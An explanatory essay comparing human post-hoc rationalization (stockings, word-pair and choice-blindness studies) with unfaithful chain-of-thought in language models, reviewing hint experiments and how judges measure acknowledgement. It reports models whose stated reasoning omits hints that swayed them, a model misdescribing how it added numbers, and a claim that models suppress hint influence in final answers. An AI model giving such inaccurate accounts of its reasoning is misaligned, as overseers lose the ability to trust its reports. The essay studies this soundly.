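# Post-hoc rationalization in humans and unfaithful chain-of-thought in AI models

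## What makes a stated reason true or false

Post-hoc rationalization means giving arguments for a conclusion that a person or machine has already reached in some other way. Psychologists have looked for it in people since at least the 1970s, often by influencing people's choices without their knowledge and then asking them to explain those choices. AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Both groups have found stated reasons that sound sensible but did not produce the choice.

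Two invented cases show the pattern. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes a shopper, Roberto, who chooses from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. He picks the pair on the far right because of its position, but he doesn't know that position influenced him. When the experimenter asks why he chose it, he says it was the brightest. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question, the model may copy that sum into its last step and answer 32. Its text still looks like a calculation and doesn't mention where the number came from.

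A stated reason is what a person or model says led to a choice or an answer, whether or not it is true. Roberto's answer and the model's written steps are both stated reasons. A cue is something an experimenter adds or moves to sway an answer, such as the position of the stockings or the planted sum. Roberto's case is based on a real consumer survey by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and the triangle case is based on many experiments with planted hints.

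Roberto makes two claims, one about the stockings and one about himself. Bortolotti separates them with three more shoppers. Sylvia also takes the right-hand pair and says it was the brightest, but she did see it as brighter and chose it for that reason, so her account of her choice is true even though she is wrong about the stockings. Freya chooses a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it for its softness. Her account is false even though the nightgown is softer than the others, so feeling the fabric would not reveal the error. Swati uses Roberto's words, but she thinks the experimenter wants a good reason for choosing that pair, and she makes no claim about what moved her. The truth of a stated reason, as an account of a choice, depends on whether the reason led to the choice. Checking whether the reason is a good one, or whether it accurately describes the goods, does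 not test this.

Roberto is confabulating, which means he gives a false account of his own reasons without intending to deceive. The word also has a clinical use. Bortolotti describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage, who said he had been married for four months when it was 30 years, and who explained his four children by saying that they were adopted. Her definition of confabulation is a little wider than "false account" because it includes any explanation given without the relevant evidence, even one that is right by luck. Researchers who check accounts against a known cause will score a lucky guess as accurate, so in practice they measure only the false accounts.

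In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) attribute sincere people's mistakes about their own reasons more to how the mind works than to any wish to hide from oneself. Much of the processing behind perception, judgement and attitudes is inaccessible to introspection, however hard a person tries. They cite joggers who, after a long run, overstated how steep a hill was when asked to describe it, but could still set a tilting board to match its slope. Bortolotti adds that people in Roberto's position are unaware of their ignorance, so "I have no idea" seldom occurs to them as an answer.

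Post-hoc rationalization overlaps with confabulation, but they are not the same. A barrister writing a brief argues for a conclusion that her client fixed in advance, and she misleads nobody about how she arrived at it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of post-hoc rationalization to models in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They count reasoning steps as post-hoc when the model builds them backwards to justify a predetermined answer.

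An account of how a model reached its answer is usually called faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness. Each step must causally affect the answer, so a step fails if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The account must disclose every factor that was critical to the result, though not every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by the ordinary standards of logic or law. They are inconsistent about soundness, calling it "not a strict requirement" but treating all four conditions as jointly necessary a few lines later. Sylvia's case is an argument for dropping the soundness condition, because a faithful account of a bad decision should include the bad reasoning.

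A correct answer does not show that the stated reasoning is faithful. Two specialists labelled reasoning texts for Shen and colleagues. Of 1,183 cases, 185 paired a correct answer with an unfaithful account, and 189 paired a wrong answer with a faithful one. The specialists could not see inside the models, so they based their labels on signs in the text, such as skipped steps.

The difference between a faithful account and a plausible one matters most when someone grades the account. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they made a decision, whatever its result, while under outcome accountability, others judge them on the result, whatever the method. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) sets out the case for each. Defenders of process accountability say that employees control their methods but not their luck, so judging results rewards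 the lucky. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that procedures decay into ritual and supply excuses for failure, and that pressure for results makes people inventive. Machine learning has a counterpart in process supervision, in which developers train a model with feedback on its reasoning steps rather than only on its final answer. A manager who asks for a justification and a grader who scores written steps both want to reward good thinking, but they have to judge it from the stated reasons.

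### Before, during and after the decision

A person can state reasons before deciding, for example by listing the pros and cons of two flats. She can also state them while deciding, by thinking aloud, or afterwards, in reply to a question. Stating a reason can affect a decision only if she does it before the decision is made. Roberto explained his choice of stockings after making it, so his explanation could describe the choice but could not have influenced it. A list of pros and cons written beforehand may be part of how the person decides.

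A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Shen and colleagues represent it as a sequence of steps, C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), that the model produces in response to a query and then uses to produce an answer, a. Everything the model has written so far becomes input for the next word, so the steps can shape the answer. But the question alone may have fixed the answer, in which case the steps are an argument for an answer they did not shape.

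Most of the human evidence concerns reports that people made after choosing. Comparing shoppers' explanations with chains of thought therefore means comparing descriptions of a finished act with text that may have been part of the act. Models can also report afterwards, and the literature does not always distinguish these reports from chains of thought. Barez and colleagues, for example, list among the failures of chain of thought a case in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. It gave that description after doing the sum, so the description is better compared with Roberto's remark about brightness.

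### The cue test

No one can watch a reason produce a choice, in a shopper or in a model. Experimenters get round this by supplying one of the causes themselves. They decide at random who sees the cue, or where the cue points, and measure how far the answers shift. Then they read the stated reasons and count how many mention it. Two quantities come out of this:

*cue effect* = (share of cued answers when the cue is present) − (share of cued answers when it is absent)

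*acknowledgement rate* = (answers that the cue changed and whose stated reasons mention it) ÷ (all answers that the cue changed)

The "cued answer" is the answer that the cue favours. Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once without a cue and once with a note that a professor favours option B.

| Answer without the note | Answer with the note | Cases | Reasons mention the professor |
|---|---|---|---|
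| B | B | 30 | 0 |
| another option | B | 40 | 10 |
| another option | another option | 30 | 0 |

With the note, 70 answers in 100 are B, and without it 30 are, so the cue effect is 40 percentage points. The note changed 40 answers, and the stated reasons mention it in 10 of them, an acknowledgement rate of 25 per cent. The reasons for the other 30 leave out something that made the difference. The reasons for the 30 answers that would have been B anyway also omit the note, but correctly, so it would be a mistake to count all 60 omissions as bad accounts.

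Studies of people are harder to interpret, because a shopper who chooses twice remembers her first choice. Researchers usually compare two groups instead. Suppose 70 of 100 shoppers choose B with the cue, 30 of 100 choose it without the cue, and 10 mention the cue as a reason. These totals don't show which 40 shoppers the cue moved. The 10 who mention it may all be among those 40, or some or all may be people who would have chosen B anyway and wrongly credit the cue. The acknowledgement rate among swayed shoppers could therefore be anything from 0 to 25 per cent. Leaving aside chance differences between the groups, the totals do show that at least 30 swayed shoppers didn't mention the cue. If the cue also drove a few people away from B, it pulled more than 40 towards it, and the number who didn't mention it is higher still. A group study can thus show that confabulation is common, but not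 which people confabulated.

The paired version is easy to run on models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran it on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young counts a hint as having influenced the model only if the answer differs from the one the model gave without the hint and matches the hint's target. Of 35,856 runs with a hint, 10,276 met both conditions, and the acknowledgement rate (which Young calls the faithfulness rate) is calculated only from those. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) also aim each hint at an option the model did not pick at first, so the case in the top row of the table never arises.

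Pairing does not remove chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on a second try, with or without a hint. If repeating the questions without the hint would have changed 5 of the 100 answers to B, then the professor did not cause about 5 of the 40 changes, and the model is right not to mention him in those cases too. Young ran each question once without a hint, at the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. This reduces the problem, but only repeated runs without the hint would measure how much of it remains.

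The count of mentions depends heavily on how they are detected. Young used two methods on the same runs, in which a supposed Stanford professor's opinion had swayed the model's answer. One method accepted any telltale phrase and passed doubtful cases to a panel of models, and it found acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of runs. The other asked a single language model to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and it found acknowledgement in 53.9 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava checked their automatic judge against human labels. The judge agreed with the labels 80 per cent of the time but caught only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. A low acknowledgement rate may therefore be partly due to the judge.

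### False, incomplete and dishonest accounts

A stated reason can be true even if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. Sylvia may have seen the right-hand pair as brighter because it was on the right, a possibility that Bortolotti allows. Her reason would then be true but incomplete, since she chose the pair for its brightness but its position made it look brighter. Roberto names a cause that had no effect, yet the cue test scores both reasons the same.

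Zaman and Srivastava raise this objection for models. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any short account of it has to omit things, so an explanation may leave out a hint only because it is compressed. For the first of their two kinds of evidence, they sampled up to 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following runs mentions the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, that chance was close to 0.9 for one small model, but it stayed below 0.5 for two others and barely rose with *k* for subtler hints. This is weaker evidence than they take it to be, because the chance of at least one mention must rise with more tries. If each run had an independent 10 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 runs would produce at least one mention 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), even though 90 per cent of explanations would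 still leave him out.

Their other evidence is causal. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. In their main tests with the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more probable, so the text had carried part of the hint's influence. The reasoning might still be a rationalization, though, because steps that argue for an answer will make it more probable even if the hint had settled the matter before the model started writing.

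Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they count completeness as part of faithfulness, and few factors matter more than a cue that changes the answer. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what an explanation should provide. An omitted cue doesn't settle whether the written steps contributed to the answer, but it makes the explanation inadequate for a reader who needs to know what would have changed the answer, even if the rest is true. Conversely, a model can mention a hint in passing while checking its answer, even though the hint did not influence that answer.

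A liar knows that an account is untrue and wants others to believe it. Neither formula measures knowledge or intention, so even a very low acknowledgement rate does not show that anyone lied. In a keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users read, and suggests that models recognize the influence and "systematically suppress" it. But final answers are short and leave out most of the working, so ordinary omission would also produce a gap. Evidence of concealment would have to show more, for instance that a model omits the hint more often than other steps that influenced the answer just as much.

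## Influences that people and models leave out of their reasons

The consumer survey behind Roberto's story was one of several small experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a paper that made doubts about self-reports famous. Nisbett and Wilson used these results and older research to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Critics have since narrowed that claim considerably, and AI researchers have designed a very similar experiment for language models.

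### Stockings, detergents and swinging cords

In two studies by Nisbett and Wilson, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked passers-by in shops which of four garments was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. In one study, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and in the other, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson had meant to study the effect of scent, but their attempts to vary it failed, and they noticed instead that people favoured garments on the right. Shoppers picked the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, and most seemed worried by the question.

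In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt a particular answer later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues raised the share of target answers, on average from 10 per cent among students who had not learned the cue to 20 per cent among those who had. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

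When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed anything, and they calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

*awareness ratio* = (people who reported an influence) ÷ (cued people who gave the target answer − uncued people who gave it)

The awareness ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. A ratio of 0 meant that nobody credited a word pair that had influenced some of the answers, while 244 per cent meant that far more people credited the pair than it can have influenced. Unlike an acknowledgement rate, the awareness ratio divides the number of people who credited the pair by a group-level estimate of how many it influenced, so it could be exactly 100 per cent even if everyone who credited the pair was mistaken.

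Like other group comparisons, the experiment cannot show what influenced any one student. About half of those who gave a target answer would have done so anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that their cues may have been necessary but not sufficient, so people may often have been right that something else mattered more.

In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Whenever someone found a solution, he asked for a different one. Most people could not find the hardest solution, which is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and the person typically found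 the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. People then said that the idea had just dawned on them. One of them, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Maier also showed some people a decoy before giving them the real hint. He twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help with the problem. Everyone who saw the decoy said that it had helped and denied that the real hint, the moving cord, had. This makes it hard to interpret the reports of people who correctly named the real hint. They may have remembered how the idea came to them, or they may have looked for a likely cause and chosen the real hint because they had not seen a more plausible decoy.

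People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, people rated a film after watching it while a power saw ran in the hall. Of those who heard the saw, 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, though their ratings were no lower than those of people who had watched in quiet. Most viewers who watched with a badly focused projector, however, correctly said that the poor focus had not affected them.

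In one experiment, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. They insisted that disliking these traits had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike the traits.

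### Common sense as a source of reasons

Nisbett and Wilson explain all these errors the same way. When people are asked why they did something, they judge which causes would plausibly have led to it and mistake that judgement for a memory of what happened. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that her worst enemies were not there. Such judgements draw on causal theories. Some are explicit rules, such as stopping for a red light, and others are unstated cultural assumptions or patterns the person has noticed. When no such theory is available, people look for a cause that resembles its effect. For example, a twirling weight looks more like a pendulum than a moving cord does, and the weave of a stocking seems a better reason for liking it than its place on the table.

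If people answer this way, outsiders who share their theories should give the same answers. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with an application file from a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts independently: whether she was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would affect them. The table gives the correlations.

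| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly identified what had shaped their ratings of the woman's intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. For the other ratings, the two groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

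Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They add that their own predictions were poor, since most of the cues they expected to work had no effect and many that they expected to do nothing mattered. This partly eases the concern about how they chose the situations, and it fits their theory, because psychologists who rely on the same common sense as everyone else should predict no better. But the situations were not a sample of ordinary choices, so we cannot estimate from the results how often ordinary explanations are false. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit him.

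### What the critics changed

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests, and that the job-application data, properly analysed, gave clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them. Comparing averages can hide accurate reports. Suppose the coffee incident made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the analysis would not show that the readers were right. Since each reader saw only one version of the file, no one knows how the coffee incident affected any particular reader.

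Each correlation in the table is also based on averages for only five facts. With five points, an observed correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.85 to 0.9. That is too little data to support Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the readers' accuracy on these ratings was "literally nil".

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, challenge the stocking example with an argument they credit to Smith and Miller. They argue that a fair test of awareness has to ask people about the information they were using when they chose. You may order spinach because you believe it is healthy, and believe that because your mother once told you so. Even if you have forgotten what she said, you can still explain your order correctly. On their account, position influenced the shoppers' choices indirectly, as the mother's advice did yours.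 Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, usually from left to right. If they preferred each new pair so long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up choosing the last of the identical pairs. A shopper who did this would be right to say that she compared quality and to deny that she chose by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

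The explanation is plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers held off from choosing what they saw first. But no one asked the shoppers how they had compared the stockings. If they had all followed the rule strictly, they would also all have chosen the rightmost pair, and some chose the leftmost. The comparison with the flats supports the shopper less than it seems to, because the day of the week made no difference in itself but the order of the viewings did, and a tenant who denied that would be mistaken. Likewise, the shopper may be right that she was judging quality but wrong that she would have picked the same pair if it had been elsewhere on the table. Whether her denial is true depends on whether the interviewer was asking what she was thinking or what would have changed her choice.

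*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics about introspection are confused in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself. They also treat introspection as if it were the same as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. If that is right, Roberto's answer shows a failure of inference or memory and is little evidence about introspection. But this defends introspection better than it defends his answer, which is still wrong whichever faculty produced it. Someone who asks a shopper why she chose a pair usually wants to know the cause.

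The claim that observers predict people's responses as accurately as the people themselves has held up worst. Newell and Shanks cite three later studies, from 1981 to 1989, in which people's self-reports predicted their responses better than observers did.

The accuracy of people's reports also depends on how they make the judgement. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the job-application study with 96 business students. They told half of them to form an overall impression of the applicant and the other half to memorize as many details as they could. Across twelve combinations of fact and rating, the students' reports correlated 0.25 with the real effects in the impression group and 0.97 in the memory group.

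The memorizers' reports correlated at 0.85 with those of the students who formed an impression as they read, but the two groups' ratings differed. The students who formed an impression thought the clumsy applicant nicer than the memorizers did. They also tended to hold the car accident against her, while the memorizers thought it made her more sensitive to other people's problems. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorizers' reports were accurate because they reached their ratings only at the end, by applying the same common-sense theories that they then used to explain them. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's account of where stated reasons come from, but also shows that reasons from that source can be true.

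The evidence still supports a more modest claim than the original, that a cue can change what people choose without appearing among their reasons, and that the reasons they give instead are usually ones other people would find sensible. The word pairs are the best evidence for this. The students remembered the pairs and had no obvious reason to be embarrassed by them, whereas a shopper might deny an effect of position to avoid looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. The pairs accounted for about half of the target answers, and almost no one mentioned them unprompted, so most of the students they influenced must have left them out, even though those students can't be identified individually.

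### Hints in a model's prompt

Young traces the model version of this experiment to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One feature was an answer attributed to an authority. Another was a pattern in the position of the right answers to the worked examples, a cue similar to the position of the stockings. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them.

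Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice exam questions. Two put social pressure on the model by citing an expert's opinion or claiming that the model had given the same answer before. A third marked an option with a visual pattern. The others placed the answer in the question's metadata, in the code of a grading program, or in a message about unauthorized access to the answer. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on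 average than those that mentioned it.

Young's own study, *Lie to Me*, gave its 12 models the same six categories of hint and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7 per cent across all changed answers. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B each have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. In two families, DeepSeek and Qwen, the newer model acknowledged hints more often than the older one, though two pairs of models are weak evidence of a trend. Neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' covers a proprietary model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, so their figures may not apply to today's leading systems.

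The kind of hint mattered a great deal. The table gives Young's results for the five hints that he put into words, as measured first by the Sonnet judge and then by his method combining telltale phrases with a panel of models.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Rate by Sonnet judge (%) | Rate by phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
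| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The metadata gives this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access to the key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

How open models seem about social pressure depends on the judge. By the combined method, they acknowledged the professor more often than any other hint. Using the Sonnet judge, Young concludes that they are least open about social pressure, perhaps because deferring to an expert conflicts with training to reason independently. Since the two methods disagree, this finding may not need explaining. If it does, a simpler explanation is that a stolen answer key invites comment because it is a strange thing to find in an exam question.

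A sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list of options. It is the study's closest parallel to the stockings, but it changed only 186 answers in 5,976 runs. Young left those answers out of the rates because the hint added no text for the reasoning to mention. They still give a rough ceiling on how often an answer shifts to the target by chance. If all 186 were chance changes, and equally many occurred under the hint about an earlier conversation, then that hint influenced only 464 of its 650 changed answers. The Sonnet judge found acknowledgement in 231, so the rate would be 50 per cent rather than 36. The same correction would matter much less for the hints that changed thousands of answers.

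All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make the models look more faithful than they are. He cites Cornish and Rogers (2025), who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones across 445 logic puzzles. A hint that contradicts a model's working creates a discrepancy for the model to address, but the model can leave out a hint that agrees. If that pattern holds more widely, tests with misleading hints will understate how often models fail to mention helpful ones.

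### When a mention counts

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined the disagreement between judges by applying three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. The Sonnet judge gave the lowest average, 69.7 per cent. A list of 38 phrase patterns gave 74.4 per cent alone and 82.6 per cent with the panel of models added. However, Young's breakdown by hint implies about 82 per cent for the phrases alone, so one set of figures must contain an error, and it is hard to tell how much the panel contributed.

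The professor hint shows where the methods part ways. In 883 cases the combined method found an acknowledgement and the Sonnet judge did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Some disagreement would arise by luck, so Young reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two methods agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rate. For the professor hint, the methods agreed on 56.5 per cent of cases, and chance alone would have produced 53.7 per cent. Kappa is therefore 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the grader hint, kappa is 0.42.

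The phrase list counts any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge checks for dependence on it, so the two can disagree. Suppose a shopper says, "I did notice that this pair was on the right, but I chose it for the sheen." A phrase list would count this as acknowledging the position, but if the position did sway her, her account is false. The stricter standard is better for finding out what produced an answer, but the Sonnet judge's verdicts may still be wrong. Young had no human labels to check them against and could only compare them with the other method, whose panel saw each chain of thought cut to 4,000 characters, a small part of the longest ones.

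The choice of judge changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the combined method, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh by the Sonnet judge, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These changes contradict Young's description of the relative rankings in *Lie to Me* as stable across the two methods. Comparing scores from separate studies is even riskier. DeepSeek-R1 scores 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 or 94.8 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the gap between 39 and 74.8 to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Neither study shows how much each factor contributed.

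### Silence and incompleteness

Even a perfect judge would not settle what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava, who attribute many omissions to compression, first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three sets of reasoning questions. For every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80 per cent of the changed answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on the same cases.

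One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. A change means that the reasoning contributed to the answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. The other test trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the answer changed in at least half of the cases that could be tested, regardless of the questions or hint used.

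These results count against treating every omission as proof that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, but both tests have limits. Where removing the reasoning changed 20 per cent of answers, the question and the hint were enough to produce the other 80 per cent. A chain of thought passes the forgetting test if any one of its steps matters, so longer chains have more chances to pass. The test also measures the answer that the model gives without writing anything, so a pass shows that the model relied on knowledge related to a step, not that writing the step down made a difference. The two tests often disagree. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, did comparatively well on the dots test and badly on the forgetting test, while the Llama models did the opposite.

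Chen and colleagues reported that chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which is evidence against the idea that models leave hints out mainly to save space. Zaman and Srivastava cite some evidence for that idea from Chua and Evans (2025), who found that models trained to reason at length mentioned hints more often than other models, though that training changes much more than length. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, have also objected that the hints themselves may contribute to the omissions, because a model can follow any of them by copying a letter and needs no written reasoning to do it.

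### The same choice with and without the cue

In the experiments on both people and models, the experimenters chose cues that they thought might go unmentioned, so neither an awareness ratio from 1977 nor an acknowledgement rate from 2026 measures how often everyday explanations leave out something important.

The human research had two controls that Young's study lacks. Maier used a decoy and found that people will credit a cause that had no effect. Young scored only the answers that a hint had changed, so his rates don't measure how often a model credits a hint that had no effect on it. Nisbett and Bellows asked outsiders to guess the causes. The equivalent would be to give a second model the question, the hint and the answer, and ask it what had influenced the first model's answer. If its guesses were as accurate as the first model's own account, that account would be no evidence that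 the model can report on itself.

With a model, an experimenter can run the same choice with and without the cue, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many people their cues had moved. This answers most of Smith and Miller's complaint about averages, because each stated reason can be compared with the change it ought to explain. Experiments on models can also address Newell and Shanks's objection. They proposed that position influenced shoppers through an honest comparison of quality. No one can isolate a shopper's comparison and see what choice it would lead to without the table, but Zaman and Srivastava did the equivalent with a model by moving its written reasoning to a prompt without the hint.

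## Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson's group comparisons could not do. They asked people to explain choices those people had not made. Most did so without objecting, an effect the Lund group named choice blindness.

### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up each pair, and the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive. He then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For some pairs, he asked her to pick it up and say why she had chosen it.

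For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face in the pair behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across to the participant and used his sleeve to cover the photograph that stayed behind. She picked up the face she had just rejected, and he asked her, as usual, why she had chosen it.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at once, even though any sign that something had gone wrong counted as noticing. Afterwards the experimenters interviewed everyone with increasingly pointed questions. They asked the people who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, and 84 per cent said they would. The experimenters then described the trick and let those who said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Including these identifications, some of which may have been guesses, people caught no more than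 26 per cent of the swaps. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones.

### Reasons for real and swapped choices

Some of the reasons were certainly false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say she did so because of the dark hair, which only the woman on the swapped card had. Other remarks fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. This shows that the participant remembered something about the face she had chosen, but not that she had chosen it for the smile, so Johansson and colleagues go too far in calling it an unquestionable case of truthful report. Still other reasons, such as a nice face, suited either photograph, so they could be true accounts of the original choice even though the participant gave them while looking at the wrong card.

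Raters who did not know which choices were real scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no differences between real and swapped choices. The reasons for swapped choices were about as long and contained no more laughter. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 per cent of those reports.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences between reasons for real choices and reasons for choices people had not made. They analyzed 391 reasons from a new group of participants, counting hedges, pauses, nouns, adjectives, pronouns and many other features. When people talked for up to a minute, they used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about choices they had really made, but no difference remained statistically significant after correction for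 the number of comparisons. Using the same methods, the researchers found more than twenty differences between men's and women's reasons, so the methods were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

These similarities show that a listener cannot tell from the wording whether someone is explaining a real choice. The Lund group suggest that, on a radical reading, they also make confabulation the norm, so that truthful reports need proof. That doesn't follow, because a report can be true even if a confabulated one sounds the same. Wording is a poor guide to truth in any case. Software that uses it to separate deliberate lies from true statements gets only about 60 to 65 per cent right, according to research that Johansson and colleagues cite.

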